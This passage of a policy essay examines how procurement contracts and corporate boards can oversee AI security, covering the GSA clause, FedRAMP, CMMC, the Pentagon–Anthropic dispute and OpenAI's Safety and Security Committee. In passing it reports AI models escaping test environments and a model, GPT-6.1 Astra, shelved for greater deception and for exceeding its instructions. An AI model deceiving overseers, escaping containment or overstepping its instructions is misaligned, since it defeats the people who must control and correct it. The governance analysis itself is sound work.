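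The newest American rule is a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. The clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on October 19, 2026, and covers chatbots, agents and office software that contains a language model. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main terms. The supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that favours accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may test the model and suspend its use at any time. The supplier has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

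Seven days is a long time for an agent with access to sensitive files. The clause also caps what a supplier owes for removing its system after a termination for fault at 25% of the order. If removal cost $300,000 on a $400,000 order, the supplier would pay at most $100,000. The agency would have to pay the other $200,000, so it might tolerate the fault instead.

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of public buyers updated in March 2025, have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. They closely follow the AI Act, with terms on risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The clauses are voluntary, and each buyer has to add its own thresholds and the ordinary terms on price and liability.

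The British government's 2020 guidelines for AI procurement advise buyers to assemble a team with varied skills, study the data before going to market and avoid systems that nobody can explain. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) adds principles such as lawful, ethical and secure use and meaningful human control. A 2025 procurement notice suggests questions about bidders' use of AI, but the answers don't count towards a bid's score.

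IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard published in 2025 by an international engineering association, focuses on the buyer's process, from defining the problem through evaluating the supplier and its product to monitoring the contract. It would help Wexcombe ask better questions, but the hospital would still have to decide how many missed messages it could accept.

| Rules | Force | Principles |
|---|---|---|
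| OMB memoranda on buying and using AI | Binding on federal agencies | Competition, privacy, performance, human oversight of high-impact AI |
| OMB memorandum on "unbiased AI" | Binding on federal agencies | Truth-seeking, ideological neutrality |
| GSA clause | Mandatory in the GSA contracts it covers | Protection of government data, accuracy, notice of changes |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity |
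| UK guidance | Mostly advisory | Lawful, ethical and secure use, human control, openness |
| IEEE 3119 | Voluntary | A careful process for finding and managing risk |

### Where the rules conflict

The EU clauses and the American order conflict most sharply over bias. Under the EU clauses, suppliers are to check their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and correct it. The American order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models. Wexcombe's fairness term would probably satisfy both, because it only compares how often the agent misses an emergency across groups. A supplier that retrained its model to change how it describes different ethnic groups might have more trouble, because it could present the change as a legal duty in the EU but still have to convince a US official that it wasn't ideological.

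GSA's final clause reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It drops most of the "unbiased AI" wording but still lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collects reactions to the change. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed it and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "ideological content" means. Her objection points to a practical problem, since suppliers can't prepare for a test without knowing what it covers.

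Nationality is another source of conflict. American policy favours AI made in the United States. The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems", and the final clause still contains requirements on foreign control. A European supplier could meet every technical term in the EU clauses but lose an American contract because of who owns it.

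The rules also differ on how much a buyer may see. OMB discourages agencies from asking for sensitive technical data such as model weights, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). The EU clauses for high-risk systems give the buyer a right to audit and to receive technical documents. OMB is right to discourage requests for weights, because every extra copy could be stolen and few agencies could learn much from the files.

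### Evidence from Cyber Essentials

Purchasing rules for AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but governments have attached security conditions to ordinary contracts for more than a decade.

Britain launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 and soon made it compulsory for some central government contracts, such as those that involve sensitive personal data. It covers five basics: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and protection against malware. Like the IASME scheme, it has a cheap first level, which starts at about £320 plus tax. At this level, an outside body checks the firm's self-assessment. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the firm's systems.

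The five basic controls work well against simple attacks. Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with common tools, and found that the controls fully or partly countered nearly all of them. But this result holds only if a firm applies the controls.

Evidence from working firms is encouraging, though weaker. The government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, but some of that gap may reflect which firms choose to get certified. A more relevant case is St. James's Place, a wealth management company that required about 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and reported 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. The requirement applied to all partners, so the drop isn't explained by careful firms choosing certification. But there was no comparison group,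 and other security improvements during the same years may have contributed.

Few firms adopt Cyber Essentials unless their customers require it, even though the scheme is cheap, fairly effective and more than ten years old. In the government's 2025 survey of cyber breaches, only about 3% of British businesses said they followed it.

### FedRAMP and the cost of entry

FedRAMP, which began in 2011, sets security requirements for cloud services that American federal agencies use. A supplier usually pays an accredited assessor to test its service. An agency or the programme then authorises the service, and other agencies can reuse the result, which saves much repeated work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the number of authorisations rose by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023.

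Suppliers gave the GAO estimates of $300,000 to $3.7 million for the cost of getting FedRAMP authorization. In 2025, FedRAMP began a redesign, called 20x, that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. These checks should also suit fast-changing AI products.

In a 2019 review, the GAO found that 15 of 24 agencies did not always follow the requirement to use FedRAMP, and that one of them used 90 cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation. Authorisation also does not guarantee security. In 2023, hackers linked to China took about 60,000 emails from State Department accounts on Microsoft's cloud service, although Microsoft's cloud had long been part of the programme. A federal review board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. No good study shows whether authorised services suffer fewer breaches than comparable unauthorised ones.

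### CMMC and false claims

For years, American defence suppliers that handled sensitive information had to follow 110 security requirements, but the Pentagon mostly accepted their claims of compliance without checking. In 2019 the department's inspector general examined a group of contractors and found that they had not consistently applied the requirements, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multi-factor authentication.

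The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which started to appear in contracts in November 2025 and phases in over three years. Firms with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. Many of those with more sensitive information need an outside assessment every three years, and government assessors examine the suppliers facing the most serious threats. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $105,000, not including the security itself. Tens of thousands of companies will eventually need one, but only several hundred had one in late 2025. It is too early to say whether CMMC reduces theft.

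The government can also sue suppliers under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false statements to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A whistleblower who brings the case receives a share of the money recovered, which gives employees a financial reason to report false statements, at no cost to the regulator.

In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle, and the whistleblower received $851,000. The outside assessment mattered because it gave the government proof that the company knew its reported score was wrong.

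The same law can apply to a product's security. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses and misrepresented how secure they were. The government didn't rely on a breach having occurred. This matters for AI security because buyers want to act before a criminal exploits a weakness.

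The memorandum on unbiased AI may extend this false-claims risk to a model's outputs. According to Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, agencies must treat compliance with its two principles as material to eligibility and payment. Materiality is one element the government must prove in a false-claims case. A court can decide fairly easily whether a company had multi-factor authentication, but would find it much harder to decide whether the company falsely promised a "truth-seeking" model.

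False-claims suits protect only public money. If Wexcombe is a private hospital, it would have to sue its supplier for breach of contract or misrepresentation, probably without a whistleblower's help.

### Purchases that bypass the rules

A purchasing rule works only when somebody makes a formal purchase. The city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed usually described a six-step process for inviting suppliers to compete for a contract, but their cities acquired most of their AI in other ways.

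Many tools cost too little to trigger a review. Suppose a city lets employees spend up to $10,000 a year without one, and an AI assistant costs $20 a month per person. A department could buy it for 40 people at $9,600 a year and immediately start pasting residents' records into it. Free tools and gifts can avoid review altogether. For example, Palantir, a data analysis company, donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. Cities also "piggyback" on another government's contract, usually without renegotiating it, so they inherit whatever safeguards the first buyer wanted.

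Officials interviewed for *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) described further gaps. When a supplier offers AI in response to a request that did not mention it, nobody applies the AI checklist. Purchasing rules also do not cover systems that an agency builds itself. Some agencies did not know that a checklist existed.

Three of the seven cities set up a separate AI review, which can cover free and cheap tools as well. This is a better design than a longer contract template because an AI tool's risk depends on the data it can reach, not its price. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a purchase. In one city with a mandatory review, a supplier told an official that basic performance figures were proprietary, and she cancelled the purchase. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when suppliers fell short.

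The interviews ended in June 2024 and over-represented large cities. They are good evidence of how AI bypasses the rules, but they can't show how often this happens today.

### Paperwork that tells buyers little

More than 600 public bodies, mostly American state and local governments, belong to the GovAI Coalition, which gives suppliers a form with 23 questions about their AI. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 suppliers and officials.

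Most suppliers explained what their product was for, but 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results, and 22 contained little or no relevant information about training data. One supplier claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another answered the question about performance by reporting how much time its product saved on writing reports.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that suppliers and buyers wanted different things from the form. Suppliers knew the coalition would publish many of their answers, so they wrote for potential customers and avoided anything that could help a rival or a plaintiff. The coalition mainly checked that the forms were complete. Officials who couldn't judge the technical answers often relied instead on SOC 2 or ISO certificates, which don't cover the quality of an AI system's outputs.

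The forms still helped officials start conversations with suppliers. An official who reads that a supplier manages bias through "mandatory human review" can ask who reviews the cases and how many they see. For high-risk purchases, a buyer would do better to ask five questions and test the answers than to collect 23 untested answers.

### Suppliers that can say no

Wexcombe's contract, worth $360,000 a year, may matter a great deal to the company that sells the agent, but not to the developer of the model inside it, which may never have heard of Wexcombe. The hospital can require its supplier to report a change of model, but it can't make the developer reveal how it protects the model's weights.

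City employees described the same weakness. Suppliers refused to say whether they would train their models on city data, or added AI features that couldn't be turned off to software the city already depended on. One city cancelled a video-call service over its AI notetaker, but cities can't easily stop using the software that runs their offices.

Even the federal government has had to compromise. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's June draft. The final version met some of the industry's demands. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* points out that the draft made contractors responsible for AI providers that might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

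Buying together would help hospitals like Wexcombe. Forty of them would spend $14.4 million a year in total and could share the cost of one serious test. Brundage and colleagues want governments to go further and make audits of frontier developers a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. This would give developers a financial reason to undergo audits that are now mostly voluntary. It would not affect a developer that sells nothing to the government, or a criminal who downloads an open model for free.

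Stricter conditions also favour large suppliers. A defence firm that pays $105,000 for a CMMC assessment every three years spends $35,000 a year on it. That is more than a sixth of annual defence sales for a firm that sells $200,000, but less than a tenth of one percent for a firm that sells $50 million. The small firm may leave the market, giving the buyer even less bargaining power over the remaining suppliers. Buyers can limit the damage by requiring expensive assessments only from suppliers with sensitive access and accepting a cheaper check from the rest.

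### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A buyer can also use its purchasing power to remove a supplier's safeguards. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The contract did not allow the Pentagon to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

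The Pentagon maintains that the military, not a supplier, should decide among lawful uses of its tools. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it believed the military had violated one of the company's restrictions. Anthropic denied having the access to do so and argued that the supply chain risk designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the Constitution, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

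The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so two courts heard the dispute, and they disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful and called it retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, but not to tell military contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

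On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law about the security of government supply chains and applies to the department's own systems and to contractors' work for the department. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers.

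Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argues that the panel's ruling gives the defence secretary almost unlimited power over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The panel had accepted that urgent national security grounds justified acting immediately. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case.

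The dispute has also affected civilian purchasing. Shortly after the government broke with Anthropic, GSA published a first draft clause that would have licensed agencies to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA had pulled back from this by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still overrides any conflicting supplier terms.

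Some companies may cut ties with Anthropic even where the Pentagon's order doesn't require it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

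## What a company's board can supervise

Unlike customers and auditors, who examine a company from outside, its directors can order managers to act and can replace a chief executive who refuses. But most directors work part-time, and much of what they know about the company's AI comes from the people they supervise. Good board oversight depends on making directors less reliant on those people for information.

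### From a risk limit to a finished repair

Larkfield's directors begin by deciding how much risk the company may take. They set two specific limits, because managers could not act on a general promise to "take security seriously." The claims agent must never be able to change bank details or release a payment, and managers must resolve any major security finding within 30 days.

The board asks an audit and risk committee of three non-executive directors to monitor these limits. The committee can spend an hour on a list of findings that the full board would reach at the end of a long day, though the full board remains responsible.

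The committee needs more than one source of information. Suppose that news of an unapproved tool has to pass through four managers, the last of them the chief executive, and that each passes it on 80% of the time. The directors will hear about the tool 41% of the time (0.8 to the power of 4). This can happen without anyone lying, because each manager may think the problem is minor or already solved. If an internal auditor who reports straight to the committee has a 50% chance of finding the same tool, the directors will hear about it 70% of the time.

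Larkfield's security manager and internal auditors therefore report to the committee every quarter and sometimes meet it without the chief executive. The chief executive also needs the committee's consent to dismiss any of them. Otherwise, a security manager could lose her job for embarrassing the chief executive in front of the directors.

Directors can question these reports without knowing how to attack an AI agent. They can ask who was able to add the unapproved tool, how long it would have stayed if the auditors hadn't come, and whether Larkfield's other products have the same weakness.

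A finding stays on the committee's list until someone other than the engineer who fixed it has tested the fix. If the fix is late, the committee can delay a product launch or cut a bonus. Silicon Valley Bank was warned about its problems many times and fixed too few of them.

### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends dividing the work of managing risk among three groups, or "lines". *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes how this works in a company that provides AI. The first line is the department that builds and runs the system. The second is a risk management department, which checks and challenges the first line's work. The third is internal audit, which independently examines both.

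At Larkfield, the engineer should have asked for approval before adding the tool. The security manager's staff should have compared the agent's live tools with the approved list, and internal auditors should have noticed that nobody was doing so.

Jonas Schuett applies the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He notes that it is often unclear who in such a company is responsible for managing risk. Assigning each risk management job to a line could expose risks that nobody covers and help the board oversee management. In a later article on internal audit at frontier developers, Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. He warns that the auditors can slow the company down and that senior managers may capture them.

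The three lines of defence (engineers, risk staff and internal auditors) give much less protection if they rely on the same evidence. If each line misses 20% of faults and they check independently, only 0.8% of faults will get past all three. If the risk staff and internal auditors only read the engineers' test results, close to 20% of faults could get through.

Banking offers some evidence that strong risk staff make a difference. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. Cautious banks may have chosen both stronger risk staff and safer loans, so the study doesn't prove that the staff caused the better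 results.

Directors also need to know when a line of defence is weakening. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A board should hear about any reorganisation of the company's risk staff before it happens, from the staff as well as the executives.

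### What directors need to read

A committee that meets four times a year for three hours each time, and spends a quarter of each meeting on AI security, has three hours a year for the subject. Larkfield's security manager writes the directors a two-page report, because a 90-page report would use up most of that time and a single green light would give them almost no information.

| What the report covers | Larkfield's entry for December | What a director might ask |
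|---|---|---|
| AI systems and what they can reach | One agent with six approved tools; a seventh, added without approval, is gone | Who could add another tomorrow? |
| Results against the board's limits | The agent could change bank details for 164 days | Why did auditors find this before we did? |
| Incidents and near misses | 12 changes to bank details, all genuine | How do we know there were no others? |
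| Attack tests | Three of 40 attacks worked before the repair | What haven't the testers tried? |
| Repairs | Blocking unapproved tools: due in one week | Who will check that the block works? |
| Changes by suppliers | A new version of the underlying model arrives in January | Will we test it before customers use it? |
| Disagreements | The security manager wants weekly attack tests; the head of product wants monthly ones | What would each of you need to see to change your mind? |

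The entry on disagreements is the easiest to leave out and may be the most useful. Executives often settle their arguments before a board meeting, so directors see a single recommendation and never learn that a specialist opposed it.

A frontier developer would add the number of people who can copy its model weights, the results of attempts to steal them, and any signs of misbehaviour in models that only its own staff use. It should also give the committee the unredacted reports from its outside evaluators.

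### Delaware's duty of oversight

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what the law requires of their directors. The leading case, from 1996, concerned Caremark, a healthcare company in trouble over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal violations reaches them. It also said that a claim against directors for failing to do this is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a case.

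Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf. Under a 2006 ruling, they must show that the directors either set up no system of reporting or controls at all, or set one up and consciously ignored it. Showing poor judgement isn't enough, because the shareholders have to prove bad faith.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sued after its listeria-contaminated products killed three people. They alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case settled for $60 million.

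In the SolarWinds case, by contrast, the directors won. Hackers whom the American government linked to Russia hid malicious code in the company's network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack became public. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision the next year. SolarWinds had given two board committees responsibility for cybersecurity, and although they reported little, the judge found no bad faith. The judge also noted that the directors had not allowed the company to break any law.

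The two cases set a very low standard. A board may be liable if it has no committee, but probably isn't if it has committees that do little. AI security is surely mission critical for a frontier developer, and perhaps for Larkfield. Even so, either company's board could probably satisfy the courts with a committee, regular reports and minutes.

Shareholder suits are stronger when a company has broken a specific legal duty. Meta's shareholders alleged that its leaders had let Facebook violate the FTC's 2012 privacy order, and current and former directors and officers settled for $190 million during the trial in 2025. The money in these cases goes to the company rather than to victims, and insurers often pay it, so directors may lose little beyond their reputations.

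### Rules on cybersecurity that name the board

European and British rules tell directors more directly what to do, while American securities rules mostly tell companies what to disclose.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks | Main consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy and health | Management bodies approve security measures, oversee them and take training | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most important organisations; possible personal liability |
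| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Management bodies set the firm's tolerance for technology risk and approve audit plans | Penalties under national law, which can reach individual managers |
| SEC rules of 2023 | American public companies | Companies describe the board's oversight of cyber risk, and disclose a serious incident within four business days of deciding that it is material | SEC enforcement and investors' lawsuits |
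| UK Cyber Governance Code of Practice (2025) | Medium-sized and large organisations | Boards agree on the company's tolerance for risk, get reports at least quarterly and make sure that staff rehearse for incidents | None; the code is voluntary |

NIS2 requires far more of boards than Delaware law does. A European board that approved no security measures and heard nothing about them for 26 months would breach its duties even if it acted in good faith. In serious cases, an authority can have a chief executive temporarily suspended from managerial duties. But most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law, so there has been little time to see how authorities will use these powers.

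DORA requires financial firms to keep technology risk management, control functions and internal audit suitably separate, following the three lines model or a similar one. An insurer also remains fully responsible when it buys technology from another company. If Larkfield's agent sent a claim payment to a criminal, a European insurer's board couldn't simply blame Larkfield, so the board has good reason to ask for the same information as Larkfield's own directors.

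The American rules give investors information but don't require a board to be competent at oversight. The SEC dropped a proposal that would have made companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. It also sued SolarWinds and its security chief, alleging that they misled investors about the company's defences. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC abandoned the rest in November 2025.

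None of these rules was written for AI agents. They mainly protect an organisation's own systems and services, so a board could comply with them and still know little about what the organisation's agents do to other people's systems.

### How many boards supervise AI

The accounting firm EY examined the 2025 filings of 80 of America's 100 largest companies by revenue. Forty percent had given a board committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier. The share that mentioned AI in describing a director's qualifications rose from 26% to 44%.

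These figures measure what companies disclose, and some companies may have supervised AI for years before mentioning it. A reference to AI in a director's biography also doesn't necessarily indicate security expertise, since someone who spent ten years selling AI software may know little about protecting it.

Companies outside that group are probably further behind. In a 2025 Deloitte survey of almost 700 directors and executives in 56 countries, 66% said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, and 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda. Both figures had fallen since the previous survey. But board oversight of ordinary cybersecurity has declined in Britain, where the share of businesses with a board member responsible for it fell from 38% in 2021 to 27% in 2025.

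### Do expert directors and committees prevent breaches?

Research does not clearly show whether board oversight improves security, and no study has yet tested this for AI. Julia Higgs and colleagues (2016) compared American companies with and without a technology committee on the board, using breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a committee were more likely to report a breach, but the difference came mostly from new committees and shrank as committees became established.

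Some boards may have created a committee because they already expected trouble. A good committee can also make a company look worse by finding breaches the company would otherwise have missed. Suppose that 100 companies suffer a total of ten breaches a year and detect four of them. Committees then cut the number of breaches to 7.5 but double the detection rate to 80%. The companies report 50% more breaches (six instead of four) even though they suffer 25% fewer.

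Diligent, which sells software to boards, and Bitsight, which rates companies' security, published a more favourable comparison in 2024. Among more than 4,000 companies, they found a cybersecurity expert on only about 5% of boards. Companies whose expert sat on the audit or risk committee averaged a security rating of 700, compared with 580 for those whose expert sat elsewhere on the board. This suggests that an expert needs a seat on the committee that oversees security. However, the study didn't measure breaches, and both firms profit when boards worry about security. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to appoint experts sensibly and to protect their systems well.

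NIS2 could eventually produce better evidence, because countries are applying its duties on boards at different times. Researchers could compare similar companies in countries that applied the duties earlier and later. They would still have to separate the effect of these duties from that of the directive's other security rules.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

Directors can have the legal power to act and still fail, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. The company was controlled by a non-profit board that owed its duty to a charitable mission, not to investors. On November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

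After OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board could dismiss him, but it had no plan for keeping the staff, whose shares would have lost much of their value if the company fell apart.

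Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors weren't getting the information they needed directly from the company to supervise it. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

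### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman, to make recommendations to the board (Carrier Management, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model, and OpenAI promised to give it regular reports on later models. By February 2025 the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). An interview with Kolter in Fortune (2025) describes the committee as a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases.

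The October 2025 restructuring made the committee more important. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider society as well as shareholders. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company's stock but can still appoint and remove its directors. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board.

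The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring. Under the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Few other companies place such strict limits on their directors.

The mission is less precise. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most work, "benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its latest tax filing, after including it in every earlier one. A director could use the shorter mission to defend either a cautious delay or a quick release that might speed up medical research.

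Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, found some encouraging evidence when it checked how the arrangement was working. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

The campaign also found serious gaps. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and two who joined both boards in July 2026 run businesses that are OpenAI customers. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments before the Hugging Face break-in. The committee's power to halt releases is worth much less without its own staff and a guaranteed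 flow of information, because it can't act on problems it doesn't know about.

It is also unclear how far the committee controls the rules that managers follow. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company presents important changes to the committee "for oversight", which may not require the committee's approval. OpenAI was supposed to update its older and stricter Preparedness Framework before any model reached "critical" capability. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not yet made the update when it preliminarily found that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI then promised new safeguards and slowed the model's training. Larkfield's board set its limits in advance because managers who write a limit after reaching it can put it wherever they like.

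In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. His appointment appears to satisfy another condition set by the attorneys general, that a second director besides Kolter serve only the Foundation.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A director willing to say this in public seems unlikely to approve managers' proposals automatically, though the committee's other members may disagree with him. His appointment also shows how scarce such people are, because he advises the government's testing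 centre, CAISI, and now has to stay out of all its model evaluations.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

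No public evidence shows that the Safety and Security Committee or either board took part in the decision. NPR's report attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes OpenAI's decision as "seemingly unilateral" and does not mention a board or board committee. Kolter testified in May about two formal delays, so neither was this one.

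The committee may still have influenced the cancellation, either by asking for the test results or because managers expected it to object. But under the Preparedness Framework, managers can hold back a model without the committee, so the cancellation isn't evidence that board oversight worked. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee halts or delays a release. That disclosure would settle such questions.

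If managers made the decision alone, they may also be able to reverse it alone. Jackson credits OpenAI with accepting a commercial loss, since some users threatened to switch to Anthropic, but argues that no private company should make this choice. A rival under more pressure might release a similar model.

### Anthropic's trust and founders elsewhere

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it relies on a different body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no Anthropic shares and choose some of the company's directors. The Trust was designed to choose more of the board over time, and the directors it had chosen became a majority in April 2026.

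A trust of this kind affects decisions more slowly than OpenAI's committee can, because it chooses the people who supervise the chief executive but doesn't normally approve or block particular models. The trustees don't sit on the board they appoint, so they avoid most of the overlap that Not For Private Gain criticises at OpenAI. Their power is also limited, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without their consent.

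Outside directors have even less power where a founder controls the votes. Suppose a founder owns 15% of a company's shares, each with ten votes, while everyone else's shares have one. The founder has 64% of the votes (150 out of 235) and can replace any director who objects to a release. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of this type, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in 2026.

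Directors of such companies can still ask for reports, record their objections and resign publicly. But a board committee like the one promised in September's White House accord would protect outsiders less there, because the founder could choose its members.

### Whom directors serve

Critics of board oversight object that directors owe their loyalty to the company, while much of the harm from AI falls on other people. Suppose delaying a model's release by three months would cost its developer $200 million, and releasing it now carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society should prefer the delay. But if the attack would cost the developer only $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $50 million, and directors who considered only shareholders' money would release the model.

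Becoming a public benefit corporation does little to change this. The directors must consider the interests of people other than shareholders, but Claims Journal notes that the board decides how much weight to give those interests. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how the board balances them, so the victims of an attack could not sue on those grounds.

OpenAI's mission-only rule is a better answer because it bars directors from considering shareholders' profits in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI also made this commitment to two attorneys general. To enforce it, however, they would have to find out what the directors considered, and directors who wanted to protect profits could describe almost any release as good for humanity.

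Directors have reason to address some risks without such a rule. Theft of model weights would hurt the developer as well as the public, because competitors could use the weights, so even directors who care only about profit have a strong reason to prevent it. Directors have much less reason to prevent customers from misusing a model, or to stop an agent from breaking into another company's systems.

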